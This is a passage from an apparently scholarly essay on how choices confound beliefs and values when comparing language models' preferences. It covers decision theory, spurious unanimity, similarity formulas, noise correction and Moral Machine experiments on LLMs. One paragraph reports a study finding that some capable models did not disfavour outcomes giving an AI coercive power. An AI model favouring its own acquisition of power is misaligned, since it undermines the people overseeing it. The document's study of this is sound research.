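Savage's result therefore gives unique probabilities only after someone has decided that utility doesn't depend on the state. Much of the literature excludes state-dependent utility, as Mongin does in a footnote. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) make a similar decision explicitly for language models in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They allow a model's utility to depend on its action and on whether the patient is actually ill, but not on the particular case description. Without this restriction, a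 researcher could explain any behaviour by saying that the model has no beliefs about illness and likes doing whatever it did in each case. They acknowledge that no observation distinguishes a model with such preferences from one with beliefs, and choose to count anything that predicts the illness as belief.

### Using gambles with known odds

In 1963, the statistician Francis Anscombe and the economist Robert Aumann proposed a simpler method, which *About Subjective Probability* (Bastianello and Vergopoulos, 2023) examines. The method uses gambles with known odds, such as a roulette wheel, to measure beliefs about events with unknown odds, such as a horse race. A person chooses between a ticket that pays a prize if a certain horse wins and a ticket that pays the same prize with a known chance on the wheel. The researcher adjusts that chance until the person has no preference between the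 tickets, and takes the result as the person's probability that the horse will win.

Known odds on the wheel make the measurement much easier, but the method still assumes that the prize is worth the same whichever horse wins. Suppose a person thinks a horse has a 50% chance of winning, and the prize is a signed photograph of that horse, which is worth 2 to her if the horse wins and 1 if it loses. Her ticket on the horse is worth ½ × 2 = 1. A ticket on the wheel with chance $q$ is worth $q$ × (½ × 2 + ½ × 1) = 1.5$q$. She is indifferent when $q$ is ⅔, so the researcher infers a belief of 67% instead of 50%.

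In studies of people, researchers usually offer money as the prize and assume that people want more of it. A language model has no obvious equivalent. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues point out that it is hard to justify assuming a particular utility for a model or to give it credible incentives in a simulation, so they look for signs of belief that hold whatever the model's utility is.

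Known odds solve the problem more fully when they are the odds of the events that determine the consequences. If a researcher tells both medical models that 10% of patients with certain results are ill, and both accept this, A treats the patient and B sends the patient home. This one question distinguishes the models, which no number of ordinary cases could do.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

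Computer scientists met a broader version of the problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, a method for inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases, mistakes and false beliefs.

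Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour, can be chosen freely. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. For example, a woman who takes the bus to work every morning may like the bus and be good at getting what she wants, hate the bus and be perfectly bad at getting what she wants, or want nothing and take the bus by reflex. Watching her for longer cannot help, because they already assume that the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

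Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the last two, silly as they seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a planner and a reward function, and by this measure the silly explanations are among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in any explanation also gives another of similar length, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

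This part of the argument holds for programming languages in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code, which seems a fair requirement. They also conjecture that a sensible account of human wants and biases is more complex than the silly ones, and they support this with informal arguments.

The result is less alarming given that everyone starts with some assumptions about how others think. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and that their judgements often agree. They conclude that people must share what they call *normative assumptions*, such as ideas about what roughly sensible behaviour looks like. Researchers who study language models make such assumptions too. When GPT-4o chose option A whichever order the two options came in, Mazeika and colleagues interpreted this as indifference. That was a reasonable assumption,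 but a desire for the letter A would fit those answers equally well.

Separating beliefs from weights is a narrower problem than the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe, since it arises even for an agent that reasons perfectly. Ruling out silly planners would not solve it, because models A and B both reason sensibly from what they believe.

### Agreement that rests on disagreement

Interpreting one agent's choices is hard, and the difficulty gets worse when agreement between agents is treated as evidence of shared values. Economists found this when they examined the Pareto principle, the rule that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too.

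Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which would kill him. Because only one can win, they rank the outcomes in opposite orders. Each believes he has at least an 85% chance of winning, so fighting is worth at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 to him, and both prefer the duel.

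The break-even chance is 5/6, or about 83%. Since the two men cannot both have a better than 83% chance of winning the same duel, they would never agree to fight if they had the same beliefs. As Gilboa and colleagues put it, their disagreements over tastes and beliefs "cancel out". The men's average utility is −2 if either dies and 0 if there is no duel, so an observer who weighed their wishes equally would prefer no duel, whatever the odds. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement is no reason to endorse the duel, not that society should forbid it.

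Mongin calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*, in which people share a preference but not their reasons for it. In his example, a poor country with old traditions is considering a bridge to a rich, fast-growing neighbour, and all the inhabitants want it. Some dislike the traditional way of life and expect the bridge to end it by bringing in many foreign goods and people. The rest love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience.

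He also gives a general way to construct such cases. Suppose one person thinks an event 70% likely and another thinks it 30% likely. The first values a certain consequence at 1 and an alternative at 0, and the second values them the other way round. An option that brings the first consequence if the event happens and the alternative if it doesn't is worth 0.7 to both people. The reverse option is worth 0.3 to both. They assign the same utilities to the two options, although they disagree about how likely the event is and which consequence is better.

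Such cases are easy to construct. Mongin shows that, in Savage's framework, there are infinitely many of them whenever two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of consequences in opposite orders. But this result covers every conceivable option, so we cannot use it to work out how many cases a particular list contains, or what share of the agreement between two models over 500 outcomes is spurious.

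The two people in the recipe choose differently when offered a direct choice between the two consequences, with no uncertainty. A list that includes such choices will catch some opposed values that a list of policies would miss.

### Which agreements to count

Economists have proposed several ways to decide which agreements should count. Gilboa and colleagues would count a unanimous preference between two options only if everyone assigns the same probabilities to all the events that matter to the choice. They prove that society's utilities are then a weighted sum of individual utilities, and society's beliefs a weighted sum of individual beliefs. For language models, this condition would mean comparing preferences only over outcomes for which both models assign the same probabilities to the possible consequences.

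*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a looser test, which requires only that some shared belief could justify everyone's preference. The duel fails because no single belief makes both men want to fight. But the two models in the first section that both prefer a lower speed limit, based on very different forecasts, would pass. Either forecast could lead both to choose the limit, even if they weigh deaths against journey times quite differently. The test therefore detects the starkest conflicts of belief, but passing it is not evidence of evaluative agreement.

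The opposite approach counts only agreements between people who share the same tastes. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) develops a variant for people whose beliefs are ranges of probabilities. Researchers studying language models must also choose whether to hold beliefs or tastes fixed, and for questions about values it makes more sense to fix beliefs.

Even agreement on a probability can mislead. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and an observer asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Someone who drew a white ball thinks the other person probably drew a black one, which makes the total odd, so both say that an even total is unlikely. Only a person who drew a white ball would say this, so the observer can infer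 that both did and that the total is two, an even number. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes the related objection that the condition of Gilboa and colleagues can force society to follow a shared preference that everyone would abandon after pooling their private information.

Two language models could give a recession the same 10% chance, one because it expects interest rates to fall and the other because it expects exports to grow. They might disagree on a question about a trade war, even though their weights are the same. Mongin observes that whether a unanimity is spurious depends on which reasons one counts. Similarly, whether two models agree factually or evaluatively depends on which consequences are listed. If the list includes economic growth but not its effects, two models that give growth the same weight would appear to share that value, even if one values growth because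 it helps the poor and the other because it increases national power.

### What would break the tie

To separate beliefs from weights, a researcher has to add information that choices don't contain. One way is to state the probabilities in the question, as with the 10% chance of illness that separated models A and B. Another is to measure the beliefs, for example by asking each model how likely illness is. For patient 1, A would answer 20% and B 60%. Combined with the models' decisions over many patients, such answers would show that A's cost ratio is six times B's, provided the answers match the probabilities the models used to decide.

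The remaining way to separate beliefs from weights is to assume something about one of them. If two models make the same decisions and a researcher assumes that their beliefs are the same, their weights must match too, given enough decisions close to the threshold. A weaker assumption still limits how much their weights can differ. When the models' decisions match, any difference in their odds must be offset by an opposite difference in their cost ratios. If their odds never differ by more than a factor of two, their cost ratios can't differ by much more than that either.

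Even without such an assumption, matching choices by two separately trained models are some evidence that they share both beliefs and weights, because it would be a coincidence if their differences cancelled out. With only a few questions, though, the two models only have to fall on the same side of the threshold each time, so their differences don't have to cancel exactly. Training could also produce the match, because developers largely reward models for their answers. Two models that have both learned to send patients with chest pain to hospital may still estimate different probabilities and weigh the possible mistakes differently. The evidence is stronger when there are many varied questions, including many close calls, since training is then less likely to have covered them all.

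## How shared beliefs raise preference similarity while weights stay the same

Two models' preferences can become more similar without either model's values changing, when the models come to expect the same consequences from the same outcomes.

### Four policies

In a constructed example, two models compare four policies, A to D. Each policy has two consequences, the harm it avoids and the freedom it preserves, both measured in arbitrary units.

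| Policy | Harm avoided | Freedom kept | Utility, model 1 | Utility, model 2 at first | Utility, model 2 later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Model 1 has correct beliefs about how much harm each policy avoids and how much freedom it keeps. It gives harm avoided a weight of 2 and freedom a weight of 1, so policy A, which avoids three units of harm and keeps one unit of freedom, has a value of 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. Model 2 has the opposite weights, 1 for harm avoided and 2 for freedom. At first, its beliefs also swap the outcomes of policies B and C, so that B avoids one unit of harm and keeps no freedom, while C avoids two units of harm and keeps three units of freedom.

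Each list of utilities averages 4.5. Model 1's utilities differ from that average by 2.5, 2.5, −2.5 and −2.5, and model 2's first list differs by 0.5, −3.5, 3.5 and −0.5. The products of the two models' differences for each policy add up to −15, and the squares of each model's differences add up to 25, so the correlation is −15/25, or −0.6. Then model 2 learns which policy is which, while both models' weights stay the same. Model 2's differences become 0.5, 3.5, −3.5 and −0.5, the products add up to 20, and the correlation rises to 0.8.

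Cosine similarity computed without centring the lists would have risen from 0.62 to 0.95, which a researcher might have described as two fairly similar models becoming almost identical.

All the new agreement comes from pairs in which one policy both avoids more harm and gives more freedom, so anyone who values both would choose the same way. Three of the six possible pairs are like this (A against C, B against C, B against D). Model 2 chose the worse policy in all three before it learned the facts, and chooses the better one afterwards. The models agreed on A against D all along. In the other two pairs, A against B and C against D, the choice depends on whether a unit of harm avoided counts for more than twice as much as a unit of freedom. Model 1 is exactly indifferent in both, while model 2 switches from one policy to the other when it learns the facts. The models still disagree about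 how much freedom is worth.

### Similarity as a product

The final correlation of 0.8 equals the cosine similarity between the weights (2, 1) and (1, 2). They match because harm and freedom are uncorrelated and have equal variance across the four policies. Under those two conditions, a simple formula applies to models that are partly wrong.

Suppose we measure each consequence in units that make its variance across the outcomes equal to 1, and that a model's belief about a consequence is the true amount plus an error with variance $v$. When $v = 1$, the errors vary as much as the truth does. Suppose also that the errors are independent of the true amounts and of errors about other consequences. Two models' errors about the same consequence may still be correlated, and $r$ is that correlation.

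For any one consequence, the two models' beliefs then have a covariance of $1 + rv$, where the 1 comes from the truth they both track and the $rv$ from the mistakes they share. Each model's beliefs have a variance of $1 + v$. Adding up over consequences, with the weights, gives the covariance and variance of the utilities:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(U_1,U_2) = (1+rv)\sum_c w_1(c)\,w_2(c), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(U_m) = (1+v)\sum_c w_m(c)^2$$

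Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the two variances gives the preference similarity $S$:

$$S = \cos(w_1,w_2)\times\frac{1+rv}{1+v}$$

Preference similarity is the cosine multiplied by the fraction. The cosine measures evaluative agreement. The fraction measures factual agreement, because it is the correlation between the two models' beliefs about any one consequence.

With the cosine fixed at 0.8, the similarity changes as follows:

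| Error variance $v$ | Shared error $r$ | Correlation of each model's beliefs with the truth | Correlation between the two models' beliefs | Preference similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The formula does not cover the start of the four-policy example. Confusing B with C partly reversed the truth, which a random error does not do, so two models with a weight cosine of 0.8 could begin with a preference similarity of −0.6.

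Suppose a study finds a similarity of 0.2 between small models and 0.4 between large ones. The weights' cosine may be 0.8 for both sizes while the error variance falls from 3 to 1, in which case the large models know more. Or the error variance may be 1 for both sizes while the cosine doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, in which case the large models care about more similar things. Both explanations produce the same similarity scores, because 0.8 × 0.25 equals 0.4 × 0.5. This is the old problem that choices reveal only the product of beliefs and weights, applied here to whole lists of utilities.

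The formula also assumes that both models have the same error variance. If their error variances are instead $v_1$ and $v_2$ and they share no mistakes, the fraction becomes $1/\sqrt{(1+v_1)(1+v_2)}$. A model with an error variance of 3 and a model with none would have a similarity of 0.4, which is twice the 0.2 of two weak models and half the 0.8 of two perfect ones.

### Mistakes in common

Models can become more alike without learning the truth, as the last row of the table shows. With an error variance of 1, the similarity is 0.4 if their mistakes are independent and 0.6 if their mistakes correlate at 0.5. If they share every mistake, the fraction equals 1 whatever the error variance, and the similarity equals the full cosine of the weights. In the example of the four policies, if model 1 confuses B with C as model 2 does, its utilities are 7, 2, 7 and 2. They correlate at 0.8 with model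 2's utilities, the same as when both models have the facts right.

A rise from 0.2 to 0.4 could therefore also happen without either model learning anything about the world or changing its weights, if the cosine stays at 0.8, the error variance stays at 3 and the correlation between errors goes from 0 to one third. Kim and colleagues found that models do often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. They measured agreement on exam questions, so their figure can't be used as $r$ in the formula, but it suggests that $r$ is well above zero.

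Shared ignorance can also look like a shared value. A sensible model that knows little about a consequence will keep its estimates close to the average. If it does this equally for everything, all its utilities shrink by the same factor and no correlation changes. But suppose it gives harm and freedom equal weight, knows the harm exactly, and has evidence about freedom with an error variance of 1, equal to the variance of freedom itself. Its best estimate of any difference in freedom is then half of what its evidence suggests, so its choices look like those of a model that cares half as much about freedom as about harm. If two models had this same gap in their knowledge, a researcher might report that they share a low regard for freedom.

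The more accurate two models are, the less their factual beliefs can differ. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) examines why human experts who look at the same evidence give similar forecasts, and derives how closely two experts must agree simply because both are accurate. In the simplest case, if each expert's forecasts correlate at $c$ with the truth, their forecasts correlate with each other at no less than $2c^2 - 1$. For $c = 0.9$ this minimum is 0.62, so two highly accurate models must agree substantially on facts even if they err in opposite ways. For $c = 0.7$ it is about zero, so moderate accuracy does not guarantee any factual agreement.

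### When nothing overlaps

If the weights have a cosine of zero, the formula gives a similarity of zero for every $v$ and every $r$. For example, if one model cares only about harm, the other cares only about freedom, and the two consequences are uncorrelated, shared knowledge doesn't make the models' preferences similar. Shared beliefs can reveal an overlap in weights that mistakes had hidden, but they can't create one under these assumptions.

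If the weights are opposed, more accurate beliefs make the models disagree more. Suppose the cosine between their weights is −0.4 and the models share no errors. As the error variance falls from 1 to 0, preference similarity falls from −0.2 to −0.4. For example, as their predictions improve, two models with opposite preferences about the direction of house prices will less often support the same building regulation by accident.

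The fraction in the formula never exceeds 1, so similarity cannot exceed the cosine between the models' weights. An observed similarity of 0.9 would mean that the weights have a cosine of at least 0.9. If real consequences were uncorrelated, this would show that the models share values.

### When consequences go together

The consequences of an outcome are usually correlated. People in a country that becomes richer tend to live longer and have better schools and cleaner water, and an asteroid impact is bad for all three. Suppose that one model cares only about long lives and another only about schools. If both are fully informed, their preference similarity equals the correlation between lives and schools, say 0.5. If they instead estimate these consequences with independent errors that have three times the variance of the consequences themselves, their similarity is only 0.125. Learning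 the facts therefore makes the models' preferences more similar, even though their weights have nothing in common.

The effect grows with the number of consequences. If there are twenty, with every pair correlated at 0.5, one model might give equal weight to the first ten and ignore the rest, while the other gives equal weight to only the last ten. Each model's utility is then in effect an average of ten consequences. Averaging cancels most of the variation specific to each consequence and keeps the variation they all share, so the two models' similarity is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 0.91.

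Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, credits Wilks with a 1938 proof that, given enough variables that are positively correlated with each other, almost any way of weighting them yields the same prediction. Each variable must be oriented so that a higher value predicts a higher outcome. For uncorrelated variables whose correct weights lie at random between 0.25 and 0.75, Wainer finds that replacing every weight with 0.5 loses little. He puts the expected loss at $k/96$ of the variance for $k$ variables, but his proof doesn't divide by the width of the interval, which is one half, so the figure should be $k/48$. The loss is still small, at about 6% for three variables.

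The same reasoning shows that a high cosine between weights is easy to reach. Two models whose weights are drawn independently at random between 0.25 and 0.75 would have a cosine of about 0.92 over a long list of consequences. If the weights ran from 0 to 1, it would still be about 0.75. Both figures are high almost entirely because all the weights are positive. Models that agree only that death, poverty and disease are bad, as nearly everybody does, would therefore appear to have similar values.

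Broomell and Budescu modeled how agreement between experts depends on their weights and on correlations among the things they weigh, which here are consequences. In their model, each expert combines the same pieces of information, called *cues*, using his or her own weights, plus some random noise. Over most of the range of possible values, agreement between two experts was more sensitive to the correlation between the cues than to the correlation between the experts' weights, and increasingly so as cues were added. They also simulated thousands of experts who agreed on which four of eight cues mattered most but differed over how much, and found that similarity of weights made little difference to similarity of opinion.

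The researchers tested the formula on 16 self-described baseball experts, who rated the worth of 40 unnamed players from four or five statistics each. Some groups saw closely related statistics and others saw more independent ones. When the statistics correlated at 0.74 on average, the experts' ratings correlated at 0.88, compared with 0.92 from the formula. When the statistics correlated at 0.27, the ratings correlated at 0.61, compared with 0.60 from the formula. The formula also matched an unexpected result, in which a group with statistics correlated at 0.49 agreed more closely than a group with 0.61. These results check the arithmetic more than they test forecasting, because the researchers estimated the formula's weights from the same experts' ratings, and each group was tiny. Still, the test suggests that adding up weighted consequences describes agreement between real judges reasonably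 well.

Their model requires all weights to be positive. For language models, this is a substantial assumption about values, since some may place a positive weight on AI systems having more legal rights and others a negative one. If two language models give a consequence weights of opposite sign, its correlation with other consequences can make their preferences less similar.

Consequences can also pull against each other. With the weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) and fully informed models, the similarity depends on the correlation $\rho$ between harm avoided and freedom kept:

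$$S = \frac{4+5\rho}{5+4\rho}$$

Preference similarity is 0.5 when $\rho$ is −0.5, 0.8 when $\rho$ is zero and 0.93 when $\rho$ is 0.5. So the same two models would look moderately similar on a list of security measures, which tend to increase safety and reduce freedom, and nearly identical on a list of disasters, which reduce both.

The range of outcomes on the list has a similar effect. A consequence that varies more across the outcomes contributes more to the utilities, as if every model gave it a larger weight. If harm varies ten times as much as freedom, the weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) act like (20, 1) and (10, 2), whose cosine similarity is 0.99. This is why extreme outcomes dominate the correlation on a wide-ranging list.

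### Options that are better on every count

The extreme case is a choice in which one option is better in every respect. Economists say that this option *dominates* the other, and any model that has positive weights and knows the facts will choose it, whatever those weights are. If one policy saves more lives, costs less and restricts nobody, while the other restricts some people, the choice between them depends only on what the model knows.

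With two uncorrelated consequences, one option dominates in about half of all pairs, as in three of the six pairs above. If the two consequences are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to two thirds. With five uncorrelated consequences, it falls to one in sixteen. But everyone can agree even when neither option dominates. Choosing a cure for a disease over a free kayak means giving up the kayak, but only very strange weights would reverse the choice.

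To compare models' weights, researchers need pairs that force a trade-off near the point where reasonable weights differ. In the example, A against D shows only that a model counts a unit of harm as worth more than a third of a unit of freedom. A against B and C against D separate models that count a unit of harm as worth more than two units of freedom from models that count it as worth less. A list could contain hundreds of pairs like A against D and hardly any like the other two, and informed models would agree on almost all of it.

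### Choice noise

Similarity can also rise if the models become more consistent, even when their beliefs and weights don't change. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* explains why measurement error lowers a correlation. If the errors in two lists are independent of each other and of the true values, they don't change the correlation's numerator on average, but they increase its denominator by adding spread to both lists. For example, if each list has a reliability of 0.5, a true similarity of 0.8 appears as 0.4.

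Adding noise to the earlier formula gives:

$$S_{\text{observed}} = \cos(w_1,w_2)\times\frac{1+rv}{1+v}\times\sqrt{k_1k_2}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are again the reliabilities of the two lists. This provides yet another history for the rise from 0.2 to 0.4. Two models with a weight cosine of 0.8 and perfect knowledge could have had reliabilities of 0.25 when they were small and 0.5 when they were large.

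Noise is easier to remove than belief error, because a researcher can measure it by asking the same model again. Charles Spearman's 1904 correction divides the observed correlation by $\sqrt{k_1k_2}$, which turns the 0.4 above back into 0.8. To estimate a model's reliability, one can split its answers into two random halves, fit utilities to each half and correlate the two sets of utilities. Utilities fitted to all the answers are more reliable than those fitted to either half. If the halves correlate at $h$, the reliability of the full set is about $2h/(1+h)$, so a correlation of 0.6 means a reliability of 0.75.

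Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, relays the psychologist Paul Muchinsky's cautions about the correction. It can show whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because two things are really unrelated, but it does not improve the measurements, and researchers shouldn't use the corrected figure in significance tests. These cautions matter most for the smallest models. If both reliabilities are 0.1, the correction multiplies both the observed similarity and its sampling error by ten, so an estimate of 0.05 ± 0.05 becomes 0.5 ± 0.5.

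Spearman's correction also assumes that the noise in the two lists is unrelated. If two models both react to an emotive word in the description of an outcome, their answers will shift in the same direction every time. Repeating the identical question won't expose this, and the shared reaction raises the similarity instead of lowering it, as unrelated noise would. Researchers should therefore vary the wording and the order of the options between the halves.

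Judgment analysis measures inconsistency in another way, which gives a very different result when beliefs are wrong. Researchers predict a person's judgments from the cues that the person saw, and count the share of variance that the cues fail to predict as inconsistency (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021). Suppose a researcher applied this method to a language model, using the true consequences as cues. A model that gave the same answer every time but had an error variance of 1 would score 50% inconsistent, because half the variance in its utilities comes from its mistakes. This measure therefore mixes false beliefs with noise, and researchers can separate the two only by repeating questions.

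Using the predictable share in place of reliability can still be useful, because it would correct for noise and independent mistakes together and return the cosine of the weights. It would fail if the models shared mistakes. With a cosine of 0.8, an error variance of 1 and errors correlated at 0.5, the corrected similarity would be 1.2, above the maximum cosine of 1. Schumacker advises reporting such a value as 1.0, but here that would hide a useful sign that the models share mistakes.

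### Predictions that separate the three explanations

Suppose that preference similarity rises with capability. If a single factor explained the entire rise, we would expect the following results, assuming that models share the signs of most weights and that each model's answers are independent of the others'.

| Measurement | Beliefs become more alike | Weights become more alike | Choice noise falls |
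|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity after Spearman's correction | Still rises | Still rises | Stays flat |
| Similarity on outcomes that leave little to infer | Hardly rises | Rises as on other outcomes | Rises in step with reliability |
| Agreement on pairs where one option dominates | Rises towards 100% | Does not change | Rises in step with reliability |
| Agreement on close trade-offs | Levels off where the weights differ | Keeps rising | Rises in step with reliability |
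| Similarity between models with opposed weights | Becomes more negative | Moves up towards zero and above | Becomes more negative |
| Similarity of the models' forecasts | Rises with preference similarity | Need not change | Rises only if the forecasts were noisy too |

The row on opposed weights is perhaps the most useful for existing data, because a researcher can check it with utilities alone. Better beliefs and less noise both multiply a similarity by a larger positive number, so they can't turn a disagreement into an agreement when consequences are uncorrelated. A researcher could take the subjects on which two developers' small models had negative correlations and see whether those correlations rose or fell in the same developers' larger models.

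Mazeika and colleagues provide a similar test of the noise explanation. They scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, with a separate score for coercive power, and correlated these scores with each model's utilities. Across models, the correlation with non-coercive power was moderately high and did not change with capability. The correlation with coercive power fell, and larger models strongly disfavoured such outcomes, though some capable models did not. If falling noise were the only change, every correlation should have moved away from zero by the same proportion, including the one with non-coercive power. So something other than noise probably also changed. Larger models may disfavour coercion more than smaller ones, or they may be better at recognising which outcomes involve it.

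Comparing strong models with weak ones provides a further check. If weak models differ from strong ones only through noise and independent mistakes, and all the weights have roughly the same cosine, the similarity between a strong and a weak model should be the geometric mean of the similarity between two strong models and the similarity between two weak ones. For example, if the similarity is 0.8 between strong models and 0.2 between weak ones, it should be 0.4 between a strong and a weak model. If weak models resemble one another more than this relationship predicts, they must share either mistakes or weights. The weaker models in Wang and colleagues' job tasks did resemble one another, and asking them how well they expect to do each job would help show whether they share mistakes or weights.

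## Stating the consequences in the question

A researcher can remove most differences in belief by telling every model the same facts. The question states what each policy would do instead of only naming it. For example, one policy prevents 200 deaths and requires a night-time curfew, and the other prevents 100 deaths and requires no curfew. If two models accept these figures, the fraction that measures factual agreement in the previous section's formula is 1. Any remaining difference in their choices comes from the weights they give the outcomes or from choice noise.

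### Estimating the effect of each consequence

The researcher first chooses the consequences and a few levels of each, such as 100 or 200 deaths prevented, and a curfew or none. If a consequence is uncertain, the researcher also states its probability in the question. A program then builds each option by drawing a level of every consequence at random. The draws must be independent, so that a curfew is as likely to come with 100 prevented deaths as with 200. Otherwise consequences could occur together, as they tend to in reality, and models that weigh them quite differently could look alike. Each model chooses between many pairs of options, and the researcher estimates how much each consequence changes its choices and compares these effects across models. Survey researchers call this a *conjoint experiment* and use it to learn which features of a product or a political candidate matter to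 people.

The usual estimate is the *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE. It is the average change in the probability that a model chooses an option when one consequence moves from one level to another and everything else stays the same:

$$\mathrm{AMCE}(c) = \underset{z}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\big[P(\text{chosen}\mid c\ \text{high},\, z) - P(\text{chosen}\mid c\ \text{low},\, z)\big]$$

Here $z$ stands for the option's other consequences and for the option it competes with.

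Suppose a model always picks the policy that prevents more deaths, looks at the curfew only to break a tie, and tosses a coin between identical options. If all four possible options are equally likely on both sides, it chooses them this often:

| Option | Share of its appearances in which the model chooses it |
|---|---|
| 200 deaths prevented, no curfew | 87.5% |
| 200 deaths prevented, curfew | 62.5% |
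| 100 deaths prevented, no curfew | 37.5% |
| 100 deaths prevented, curfew | 12.5% |

Preventing 200 deaths instead of 100 raises the share by 50 points both without a curfew (87.5 − 37.5) and with one (62.5 − 12.5), so the AMCE is 0.50. Avoiding the curfew raises the share by 25 points whether 100 or 200 deaths are prevented, so that AMCE is 0.25.

An AMCE can't be read as the weight a model gives a consequence. The curfew's effect is half as large as the deaths' effect, yet this model would never give up a single life to avoid a curfew. A model that thought 100 deaths were only slightly worse than a curfew would produce the same table, because only one of the six pairs of different options requires a trade-off between the two. To tell these models apart, a researcher needs more levels, such as 101, 110 and 150 deaths, or a formula that relates the stated amounts to the strength of the preference.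 AMCEs also depend on the levels in the questions, so they are comparable only between models that answered the same questions.

### Whom a driverless car should spare

The best-known conjoint experiment on moral choices is the Moral Machine, a website that collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Each question describes a driverless car with failed brakes that must kill one of two groups. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, turned the pictures into text and gave up to 50,000 scenarios to each of four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. In one scenario, driving on will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing on a red signal, and swerving will kill the man, woman and boy in the car. The scenarios state the deaths as certain, so the models don't have to estimate how likely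 they are.

The scenarios vary nine attributes. Six describe the groups: people or pets, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the victims are in the car or on the road, whether they are obeying the signal, and whether the car has to swerve. An AMCE of 0.6 for people over pets means that a group's chance of being spared is 60 percentage points higher if it consists of people than if it consists of pets.

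Most of the four models spared people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as humans do. PaLM 2 was an exception, with a slight tendency to save the smaller group. When Takemoto asked it for reasons, it often replied that fewer people would die, although the scenario described the opposite. Its apparent preference for smaller groups may therefore have come from misreading the scenario. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its choice, but this case shows that a model may misunderstand a consequence even when the question states it.

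A year later, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, repeated the experiment with 52 models. They measured the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, in nine dimensions, between each model's nine AMCEs and the average human's. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 came closest, at 0.6. The median was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open ones, but open models with more than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) also had a median of 0.9. Larger open models tended to be closer to the average human (the rank correlation between size and distance was −0.54).

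Capable models still differed a good deal from one another:

| Preference | Average human | GPT-4 versions | Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Fit people over less fit people | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The GPT-4 versions and this group of Anthropic models differ by about 1.0 in the last three rows alone. By contrast, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured pedestrians by 0.5. An update could also reverse a preference. One version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers by 0.7, and the next favoured pedestrians by 0.7. The question gave all these models the same facts about who would die.

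To see which models resembled each other, bin Ahmad and Takemoto used principal component analysis, which combines the nine effects into a few axes that keep as much of the variation as possible. Two axes kept 74% of it. The GPT-4 and GPT-4o versions, the Gemini 1.5 Pro versions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were fairly close to the average human. Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and the early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash were far from that average, at one end of the main axis, and the smaller Gemma 2 models were in a different area.

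The largest of these studies is Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, which covers 75 configurations of models with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. (For proprietary models, the sizes are published estimates.) Distance from humans, $D$, fell with size, $S$, as a power law:

$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

A model ten times larger is therefore about 21% closer to the average human. The standard error of the exponent is 0.01, and size explains half of the variation in log distance.

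Larger models also differ from smaller ones in other ways, so Takemoto fitted statistical models that give each family, such as Llama or Qwen, its own starting point and slope. The exponent stayed close to its original value, at 0.12 with all controls included. Release date added nothing once size was included, though 95% of the AI models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to appear. Models that reason at length before answering were closer to humans. The fitted coefficients put this gain at about 30% for a model with one billion parameters, disappearing at around 500 billion.

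### Close to humans, and close to each other?

If two models each lie within a distance $d$ of the human profile, they lie within $2d$ of each other, by the triangle inequality. The scaling result therefore seems to imply that large models have similar weights. The fitted curve gives a distance of about 1.4 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.7 for one with 1 trillion, so the greatest possible distance between two models of the same size falls from about 2.8 to 1.4.

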